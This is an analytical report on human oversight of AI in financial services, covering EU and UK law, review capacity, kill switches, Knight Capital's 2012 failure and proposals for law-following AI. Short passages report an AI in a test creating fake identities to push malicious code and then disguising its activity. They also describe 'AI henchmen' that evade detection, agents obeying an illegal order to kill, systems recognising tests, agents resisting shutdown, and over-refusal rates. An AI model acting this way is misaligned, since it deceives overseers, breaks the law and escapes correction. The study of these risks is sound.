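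Under the fourth paragraph, the system must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer should know, for instance, that the developer's data included few people who work irregular shifts.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement for a product, since its developer can't make a tired loan officer heed a warning.

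Next, they must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the nurse scores 40, the officer needs to know whether this means she has a 40% chance of not repaying or a better credit record than 40% of applicants.

They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer can therefore lend to the nurse anyway.

Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a surgical robot, this might mean withdrawing the blade before the power goes off. For the bank, it might mean holding unfinished applications for a person instead of refusing them.

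None of these clauses requires the loan officer to approve the refusal before the nurse receives it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the system and to stop it, and another article requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could meet these requirements with a human on the loop, in IOSCO's sense, if the officer had a realistic chance to step in.

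The fifth paragraph does require approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that compare the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The precaution makes sense because a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. But EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate, and a false match could do the most damage in these areas.

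Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law that took effect in July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the article probably wouldn't cover a bank's agent for paying suppliers, because paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list. The list focuses on threats to people's safety and rights, so an agent could lose a company a great deal of money and still not be covered.

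### When the human step is only nominal

European data protection law already gives the nurse some protection. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

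A firm may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The nurse might therefore deal with a human only after an automated refusal, so Article 22 is partly a right of appeal. It also protects only individuals, so a company whose payment went astray could not use it.

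Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then claim that a human had decided. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

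In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a harder case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells these scores to lenders. A lender rejected a loan applicant after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score, and SCHUFA outlined its methods but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

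The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

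After SCHUFA, a firm can't rely on merely having an employee at the end of the process, because the test is how strongly the score determines the result. This is the right test, since a loan officer who refuses everyone with a low score provides no independent check. But the court did not say how strong the score's influence must be. A lender whose staff overrule one score in five is probably safer than one whose staff never do, but the judgment doesn't specify a threshold. High agreement also doesn't prove that staff are careless. If the scores are very accurate, a careful officer will usually agree with them, and she shouldn't have to reject good advice to prove that she is thinking.

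Britain has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and British courts will have to work out what makes involvement meaningful. The Act also allows firms to automate more decisions than the EU does, with safeguards.

### Fifty thousand payments a day

Meaningful review takes time, which limits how much of an agent's work people can approve. At a hypothetical payments company, an agent proposes 50,000 payments a day, and a person needs 3 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 150,000 minutes, or 2,500 hours. If reviewers work 7.5 hours a day, the company would need about 333 of them, which may make the agent not worth using.

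It decides to review only the riskiest 2%. That leaves 1,000 payments, which take 50 hours and about 7 reviewers. If 1% of payments are wrong at every level of risk, the agent makes 500 errors a day. The reviewers see about 10 of them, and nobody reviews the other 490.

The review may still be useful, because "riskiest" can mean the payments that would do the most damage if they were wrong. If the company reviews the largest 1,000 payments, which average £100,000, and the other 49,000 average £500, then the 10 errors that reviewers see involve about £1 million and the 490 they don't see involve about £245,000. The seven reviewers see only 2% of the errors, but those errors account for about 80% of the misdirected money. This trigger might satisfy the company, but it would not satisfy a pensioner whose £500 went to a stranger.

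A better trigger for her would be a sign of error, such as a new payee, changed bank details or an invoice that doesn't match the order. If 20% of the 1,000 payments selected this way are wrong, the same seven people will see 200 errors, twenty times as many as before.

| What people review | Payments reviewed | Reviewers needed | Errors they see | Errors they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 50,000 | about 333 | 500 | 0 |
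| The largest 2% | 1,000 | about 7 | 10 | 490 |
| The 2% that look most suspicious | 1,000 | about 7 | 200 | 300 |

Even the better trigger leaves 300 errors a day, and that optimistically assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. The company could keep improving the trigger, but a trigger can only detect signs of trouble that somebody has thought of or seen before. If the agent misreads its instructions in a new way, the resulting payments may look ordinary.

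The company can at least estimate how many errors the trigger misses by having reviewers also check 100 payments a day, chosen at random from those it passed over. This takes 5 hours a day. With 300 errors among 49,000 payments, reviewers should find about 12 in a month of 20 working days. If they find 40 the next month, the trigger is probably failing. The random check doesn't stop most of the bad payments, so it is closer to an alarm than to approval.

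No trigger can give reviewers more time, either. If half the suspicious payments arrived between four and five in the afternoon, just before the bank's deadline, seven reviewers would need more than three and a half hours to examine them properly. To finish within the hour, they would have to spend about 50 seconds on each payment instead of the 3 minutes set by company policy. If the agent's workload doubles and the company hires nobody, reviewers must either look at half the share of payments or spend half as long on each. People lose effective authority in this way without anyone deciding to reduce it.

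One response is to let a second AI system monitor the first. The FSB's recommendations on human oversight reflect the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Bank of England also doubts that people can approve every action. The FSB accepts in its draft that AI may sometimes have to do the monitoring, while firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability. In the invented example, a second system could examine all 50,000 payments and pass the worst to a person, but it may share the first system's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model. The company would still send about 49,000 payments a day that no human had approved, and someone would have to be accountable for them.

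## A named person who answers for the system and can halt it

If people can't approve every payment an AI agent makes, they need another way to control it. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything that AI agents do. She added that regulators had not written their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that better ways of holding people accountable might be needed.

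One alternative is to make a named person responsible for the system and give her the power to halt it. She decides in advance what the agent may do and makes sure somebody will notice when it goes wrong, but she doesn't see each payment. If she does either job badly, she answers to the regulator. A ship's captain has this kind of authority. Others steer while he sleeps, but he can order the engines stopped, and he has to explain himself if the ship runs aground.

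The person who answers for an AI agent should also be able to stop it. A manager without that power is only a convenient person to blame, and an engineer who has it may wait too long if he will never have to explain why he didn't act. British financial law has a well-developed system for assigning responsibility, and stock markets have the longest experience of stopping machines.

### From responsibility to sanction

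The Senior Managers Regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had lost billions, but regulators could seldom punish the people in charge, because committees had made the decisions and no individual was clearly responsible for them. The regime has applied to British banks since 2016 and to most other regulated financial firms since 2019.

The firm first puts a senior manager in charge of each important part of its business. A bank might make one manager responsible for savings and another for technology. The regulator must approve each manager before she takes the job, and a document called a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what she is in charge of.

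She must then take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in her area. To find her guilty, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she failed to do what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing. The duty to stop a continuing breach matters for AI because a manager who could not have foreseen a fault may still have been slow to halt it.

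If the regulator proves its case, it can criticise her publicly, fine her, restrict her work or ban her from the industry. The bank is not allowed to pay the fine for her. Mills thinks personal accountability could be especially useful in a technological arms race, when a firm might treat fines as a cost of growth. A bank that expects to earn £100 million from an agent may risk a £10 million fine, but its savings manager would probably not risk losing her career.

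Regulators have already used these powers after a computer system failed. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved about five million customers to a new platform, and many could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier running the platform was ready. A bank that rents an AI model depends on the model's developer in much the same way.

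It is less obvious which manager should answer for AI. The FCA and the PRA have seen no need for a dedicated AI role, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In many firms the job will fall to the head of operations, who usually runs the technology. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the head of lending or complaints could escape responsibility by blaming the technology department. This seems right, since the head of operations may understand the agent without knowing which savings account suits a retired teacher. The danger is that each manager assumes another is watching. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their models day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

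The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises responses to a 2022 discussion paper, records that respondents thought the regime and firms' existing governance were sufficient for AI. No firm asked Mills to change the accountability model either. He agrees that it works well while people use AI as a tool or decide on its advice. He expects difficulty when a person only authorises what the AI has prepared, and more when she only observes, because a manager may then struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations for agents remain with the business and its senior managers.

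### An agent that mis-sells overnight

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent recommend and sell savings products. At 11pm one night, the developer updates the underlying model. The agent starts selling a five-year bond to customers who have told the bank they will need their money within a year. By 7am, when an employee notices, 1,200 customers have invested an average of £8,000 each, or £9.6 million in total.

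The bank has probably broken the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The manager responsible for savings was asleep, and no regulator would expect her to have been awake. The case against her therefore depends mostly on what she did in the months before.

She could have had the agent tested on many kinds of customer, including people who need their money soon. The FCA described such testing as good practice in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. She could also have insisted on notice of updates, so the bank could repeat the tests before Tuesday's version reached customers.

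A simple rule outside the model would also have helped. Ordinary software could block the sale of a five-year bond to anyone who needs the money within a year, whatever the agent recommends.

She could also have capped the number of sales, which would work even if nobody had imagined this particular mistake. A cap of 100 bonds a night would rarely get in the way if the agent normally sells 40. That night the agent sold 150 an hour, so the cap would have stopped it after 40 minutes, with £800,000 in the wrong product instead of £9.6 million.

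The bank also needed someone who could be reached at midnight and had the authority to keep the agent switched off. If the engineer on duty needs permission from a manager who is on a plane, nobody can use the kill switch.

The savings manager's duty continues after 7am. She would have a much weaker defence if she left the agent running until lunchtime to meet a sales target. Most of this harm is reversible, because the bank can let the customers out of their bonds once the agent has stopped.

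It is hard to predict whether she would be punished for missing one of these steps. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA published 20 short case studies in October, but they create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The National Law Review notes one finding that is useful for the savings manager: some firms had deployed AI before they set up clear governance, and when risks emerged, their staff had no clear route for raising them.

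David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). He has a point, because the savings manager can learn from them that she needs limits and a way to escalate problems, but not whether a cap of 1,000 sales would be negligent. The right number depends on the bank, so the FCA has good reason not to write one into a rule, but it could still publish worked examples with numbers.

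### What one manager cannot see

Mills recommends that the FCA first track how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, and explain what counts as reasonable steps in those roles. Firms should keep testing their systems after deployment and have controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds. If supervisors find that these measures aren't enough, the FCA should consider adapting the rules.

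Even a careful manager sees only her own firm. Suppose forty banks use the same model, and Tuesday's update makes it mis-sell five bonds at each bank. No bank reaches its sales cap, and five complaints in a week look normal. Someone who could see all forty banks would find 200 complaints about the same product, all starting on the same night.

Mills therefore recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms in near real time. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. The FCA's AI could draft a demand for information and show it to a supervisor, but Mills advises against letting it reach the observer level, where it would act by itself.

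In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said that the regulator was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where its data sets grow by a billion rows a day. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the agent would help supervise around 9,000 small firms, and that the FCA is acting on six of Mills's seven recommendations. The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, which would give its tools better information than complaints do.

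A supervisor who approves an AI's findings can become as careless as anyone else who approves things all day, but her mistakes should do less harm. If the tool raises a false alarm, a bank has to answer an unnecessary letter, whereas a payment agent's mistake may send someone's savings to a stranger. Problems the tool misses are more worrying, because supervisors may stop looking for anything it doesn't flag.

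### How markets stop a machine

Trading algorithms can place thousands of orders before a person has read the first, so stock exchanges had to find ways to halt them long before banks had AI agents. The exchanges' controls are the most developed version of the intervention points that Bailey wants.

In the United States, much of the checking happens before an order reaches the exchange. Some brokers used to let clients' computers trade directly on exchanges under the broker's name, without checking the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. A broker must now have automatic controls that block any order that would take a client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier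 ones.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can't use its own software to police itself, even if that software is better. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, so a named person vouches for them.

An AI agent could work under the same arrangement. If it misunderstands its goal and tries to buy a hundred times too many shares, the broker's software rejects the order without needing to know why the agent placed it.

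Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges they use. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns any shares the algorithm has already bought.

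Circuit breakers stop the whole market. In the United States, they depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25pm, close to the market's 4pm close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour. The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, without anyone having to diagnose the problem or find the courage to act.

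Breeden wonders whether AI trading will need something similar. She worries that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices, even if each firm manages its own agent well. The plan is less advanced than Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, suggests. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes agents behave like a herd. Breeden said such work could also explore whether market-wide guardrails are needed.

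### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own software. The SEC published a detailed account the following year.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part. From 27 July a technician installed it in stages on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed one. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The missed server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the signal that had once switched that function on.

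At about 8:01am on 1 August, an internal system began emailing Knight's staff about the error, and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the signal started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, and the old function then started on those too.

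Knight stopped the trading about 45 minutes after the opening. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, buying about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and selling about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. It needed $400 million from investors to survive and merged with a rival in 2013. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

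The rule was already in force that morning, but several of the controls it called for were missing. Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the exchanges. It did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have shown a few hundred becoming millions. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average pace, Knight passed the limit in about a second. Staff could watch the positions grow on a screen, but the screen gave no automatic alert. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to a serious incident.

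A market-wide circuit breaker would have been useless, because the S&P 500 barely moved that day. Knight needed a limit on itself.

The firm's engineers were entitled to disconnect the system at 9:31, but they had no instruction to stop it first and investigate afterwards. The SEC brought its case against the firm and also criticised the chief executive's annual certificate. A regulator under the British regime could have gone further and asked which senior manager was responsible for installing software, and why she had never required a second technician to check the work. It would be hard to call that precaution unreasonable, since it takes so little effort.

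### When stopping is safe

Knight's problem at least had a simple solution, which was to stop trading. When trading stops, investors keep the shares and cash they have. The exchange can also enforce the halt, since an order placed there becomes a trade only if the exchange matches it with another. But a badly designed halt can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker under which a 5% fall paused trading and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. The market crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

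AI systems differ a great deal in how closely they resemble a stock exchange.

| AI system | What happens when it stops | Who can enforce the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sells savings products | Customers' money stays where it is | The bank |
| Agent that pays suppliers | Invoices wait, and some suppliers charge late fees | The bank or the payment system |
| Fraud detection for card payments | The bank must let payments through unchecked or block them | The bank |
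| Self-driving car on a motorway | Other cars may hit it unless it pulls over first | The car's operator |
| Model that anyone can download | Only the copy that someone switches off stops | Whoever runs each copy |

The agents that sell savings products and pay suppliers resemble the trading case. The fraud detector differs because neither letting every payment through nor blocking them all is safe for long. Its designers would have to create a safe state, perhaps by going back to cruder rules that block only large or foreign payments.

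A downloadable model has no equivalent of the exchange. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can cut off every user at once, but it may not know which users are hospitals. Work is also harder to stop once an agent has passed some of it to other firms' agents, which carry on after the first one halts. These comparisons hold only if the system doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown, which was never a problem with Knight's servers.

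Stopping a system also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Imagine an insurer whose 800 employees each settled 25 claims a day, for a total of 20,000. An agent now settles all of them, and the insurer has kept only 40 employees, who can settle 1,000 a day. The manager in charge suspects that the agent is wrongly refusing 1% of claims, or 200 a day. If she is right, stopping it for three days to investigate would prevent about 600 wrongful refusals but leave 57,000 claims waiting.

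She might sensibly decide to leave it running, but if she would decide that almost every time, her power to halt the agent has become mostly formal. When the insurer had 800 employees, she could have switched the agent off on a suspicion.

A partial stop may give her the power back. Suppose the agent refuses 5% of claims, or 1,000 a day. She could let it keep paying claims but send every refusal to the 40 employees, who have just enough time to review them. This works only if somebody has built that option into the software and the employees still know how to judge a claim.

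British rules already make firms decide how long customers could tolerate losing each important service. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to test their AI systems under stress and keep fallback options. Breeden asks whether the most important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks planned to do for each other during wartime power cuts. She had cyberattacks in mind, but a bank that has to switch off a faulty AI system would need the same kinds of backup, and they would be of little use if they ran on the same model.

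### Blame for what nobody could foresee

A manager may take every sensible step and still face punishment because a machine behaved strangely. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a senior manager who approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have told her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limitations nobody can yet remove, and her firm takes imperfect precautions. The average wait for customers falls from a month to two days. For 95% of them, the result is otherwise the same as before, but for the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but thinks the matter is arguable under the current rules.

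Her defence should depend partly on the pilot. If the tool fails 5% of customers, a pilot with 100 typical customers has less than a 1% chance of containing no failures. If her pilot showed none, either the customers in it were unusual or nobody checked what happened to them. But if the failures began only after the developer changed the model, the pilot could not have revealed them, and she should answer instead for how the firm handled the change.

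The objection is strongest when a manager can't examine the tool at all. Addleshaw Goddard notes that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a supplier keeps its model secret, and that the Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque systems. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that legal experts want the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and so protect the machine and the company that made it, as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. A firm could exploit this by giving someone an impressive title without the budget to test the system or the power to switch it off.

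The reply is that liability makes caution financially worthwhile. If the bank with the overnight agent has to spend £500 to put right each mis-sold bond, the failure costs £600,000 without the sales cap and £50,000 with it. If such a failure happens once every five years on average, the cap saves £110,000 a year, so a reasonable manager would install it if it cost £20,000 a year to run. She would not have to hire night staff for £150,000 a year to approve every sale, since even perfect reviewers would save only £120,000 a year.

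British regulators don't apply a formula like this, but "reasonable steps" follows a similar logic. The manager has to take precautions that are worth taking, but doesn't have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

She should be personally liable even if the bank already pays to put things right, because her interests differ from the bank's. Her bonus may depend on this year's sales, and she may have a new job by the time the agent fails. TSB's chief information officer had left the bank before he was fined.

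Liability can also make managers too cautious. Addleshaw Goddard says that concern about personal risk may be holding back the use of AI in some areas. If the agent would have served customers better than the bank's staff, customers get worse service while the bank delays. Clearer guidance would help, because a manager who knows what the regulator expects has less reason to avoid useful systems altogether.

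The regime also punishes a bank's manager when the developer may be at fault. Mills accepts that firms and individuals remain accountable even when they don't directly control parts of a model's behaviour. The Treasury can bring the most important suppliers under the regulators' oversight, but otherwise the regime influences developers mainly through their customers. For example, a savings manager who could lose her career has a good reason to refuse a model if its supplier won't tell her when the model changes.

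A deeper weakness is that the duty depends on what a manager could reasonably have known. If AI systems become more capable and harder to understand, she will foresee less, and the duty may require less of her as the danger grows. Regulators can avoid this by treating her ignorance as a reason for tighter limits instead of an excuse. A manager who can't predict what an agent will do can still cap what it spends, or decide not to connect it to customers' accounts.

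## Legal duties placed on the AI system itself

A spending cap can limit how many sales an AI agent makes, but it can't block only the fraudulent ones. Some legal scholars therefore want the agent itself to check its actions against the law and refuse the illegal ones, even when its owner insists. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) develops this idea mainly for future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Legislators and judges would decide the rules, and the agent would apply them without needing human approval for each action.

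### What the system must refuse

A law-following agent works for its owner within the law, like a good employee. If a bank manager tells it to find customers who might want a loan, it does so, but it refuses if she tells it to forge their signatures. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

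The agent must also obey the law when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. The agents collect data from websites, search patents for product ideas and write forecasts for investors. The founder may be honest and never learn that her agents have broken a website's terms, copied a protected invention and misled her investors.

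AI systems have already chosen means like these. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, then unreleased, created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their owners whenever they expect to get away with it. If its owner would have to pay for the harm it does, a henchman avoids crimes that are easy to detect and trace. Fines on owners can therefore teach a henchman to avoid getting caught rather than to obey the law, which is the main reason to build obedience to law into the agent.

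The case for placing legal duties on AI systems is strongest in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election rival. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse that order, and some probably would. A government would lose this protection if it replaced its soldiers with AI agents willing to follow illegal orders.

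Law-following shifts some authority from whoever gives the AI orders to whoever makes the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think this shift is right in a democracy, because elected legislatures pass laws and independent courts interpret them, whereas a small group of developers chooses an AI model's values. Their argument is much weaker in a dictatorship, where a law-following agent might report a dissident because the law requires it.

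*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider programme of research. Besides obeying the law, AI systems could use judges' methods for interpreting vague rules. Designers could also copy legal structures, such as an agent's duty to ask about unclear instructions. Kolt and colleagues treat the law as a "lower bound" and expect other safeguards to go further.

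Developers have taken small steps toward making AI systems follow the law. In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws. But Kolt and colleagues conclude that companies don't generally design current systems to comply with the law, and that most legal tests of AI measure legal skill instead of obedience to the law. A model that passes a bar exam, for example, can still commit fraud.

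### When the law is unclear

Earlier scholars doubted that a machine could follow the law, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code. Programmers can do that for a speed limit but not for a duty to take "reasonable care". Today's models can read a statute directly and look up the cases that interpret it, so the hard questions are now the ones on which human lawyers disagree.

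Developers would first have to choose which laws the agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, and they care much more about murder than jaywalking. It is also unclear whose law applies when a customer in Paris uses an American company's agent on a server in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list several possible answers, including the law where the server, the developer or the people affected are located, but don't choose one.

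Suppose the founder's agent wants to copy prices from a competitor's website, and no court has settled whether this is legal. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach an odd conclusion and act on it thousands of times before anyone noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decision to a human authority.

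When predicting whether a court would find the copying legal, the agent would have to ignore any chance that it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or persuade the president to pardon it. American federal judges make a similar prediction when they have to guess how a state's highest court would rule, and they can't consider whether a judge could be bribed. The method offers little help with rules that never reach a court, including many that bind governments.

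The agent also needs a limit on how much legal risk it may take. An agent that refused every action with a 1% chance of being illegal would be useless to most businesses. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some risk is reasonable. A limit that depends on the severity of the possible harm would make sense. For example, the agent might be allowed to take a 10% chance of breaching a website's terms but not a 10% chance of defrauding a pensioner.

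If millions of AI agents act on predictions of how courts will rule, one judge's mistake could change what all of them do overnight. Human lawyers would take longer to react, and some would advise their clients to wait for an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

Somebody must also be able to correct a mistaken refusal, or the agent's misreading of a statute would bind the bank. But if the bank manager could override every refusal, the manager could still make the agent break the law. The bank could instead send disputed refusals to a lawyer who doesn't report to that manager. The problem is harder in the American government, because the president has the power to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could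 refuse to follow the president's interpretation.

### Enforcing the duty

The most familiar way to enforce the duty is to hold people liable after an AI agent breaks the law. A court could treat using an AI henchman as negligence in itself, or make the owner liable for its wrongs even if she was careful, much as employers are liable for their employees. But victims may never discover what the agent did, or may be unable to prove that it caused their loss. A company that owns the agent may have no money left to pay them, and governments are immune from many lawsuits.

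O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want some agents to pass a test before anyone may deploy them. An agent might, for example, refuse 97 of 100 illegal instructions in the test and wrongly refuse 45 of 900 lawful ones, or 5%. If a bank then gave it 50,000 instructions a day, 10 of them illegal, an agent with the same refusal rates would block nine or ten of the illegal instructions and about 2,500 lawful ones. The bank's staff would soon want to switch the safeguard off, so a useful pass mark has to limit wrongful refusals as well as illegal actions. The score may also overstate how reliably the agent refuses illegal instructions, since some AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them.

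The authors are most confident about requiring such tests in government, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent, but they worry that the requirement could slow the state's adoption of AI too much. They are unsure about requiring the tests of private companies, because a full licensing system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A lighter rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably they do so.

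The law could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman tricked them into signing. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate of good behaviour. Manufacturers could build chips that run only certified agents, which would be hard to evade but would give whoever issues the certificates enormous power.

Work on legal duties for AI systems is at an early stage. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss the research, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus. California and New York have passed laws that mention the risk of a frontier model doing things that would be crimes if a human did them, but these laws regulate developers and place no legal duties on the models themselves.

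### Duties, rights and legal personality

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and make the AI agent a "legal actor", meaning something with legal duties that need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for babies, who have rights but no duties. They compare the agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract.

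Placing a legal duty on an AI agent is useful mainly because it gives a court a standard for judging the people behind the agent, even though the agent itself has no money and can't go to prison. An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful. If an AI agent has no duties, a court can't easily find that it did anything wrong, and a firm might escape responsibility by replacing a human broker with software.

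Many offences also require a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts can't look inside a human mind either and usually infer intent from what a person did. A court could do the same with an agent that sent one set of sales figures to investors and another to the founder. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could design systems to obey the rules that would bind a human in the same job, whether or not those rules legally apply to AI. But they also point out that human concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems in either case, so this doesn't avoid the problem.

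Full legal personality would give the system rights as well as duties, such as the right to own property and to sue. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes a moral reason for granting it, that a being with enough worth of its own deserves recognition, from the reason companies are legal persons, which is convenience. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

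The practical case for placing legal duties on an AI system is strongest when nobody can trace a harmful act to a particular human decision. Fourie argues that a system could have legal agency without being a moral agent, so its legal status needn't depend on whether it has a mind. If a self-driving car were a legal person with its own insurance, a pedestrian it injured could claim from the car without proving whether the owner, programmer or manufacturer was at fault.

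Chesterman worries that if the car were a legal person, the manufacturer would tell the pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Compulsory insurance would partly answer this objection, but the law can require the manufacturer to buy insurance without making the car a person. Legal personality could shield the manufacturer from liability, and it's hard to see how it would help the pedestrian. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could grant AI personality but that none should do so for now. He would rather strengthen the duties of the people responsible and make sure they can pay.

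Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, in a statute that also covers land, plants and bodies of water. These laws stop a company from blaming an "electronic person", but they leave open which human should pay instead.

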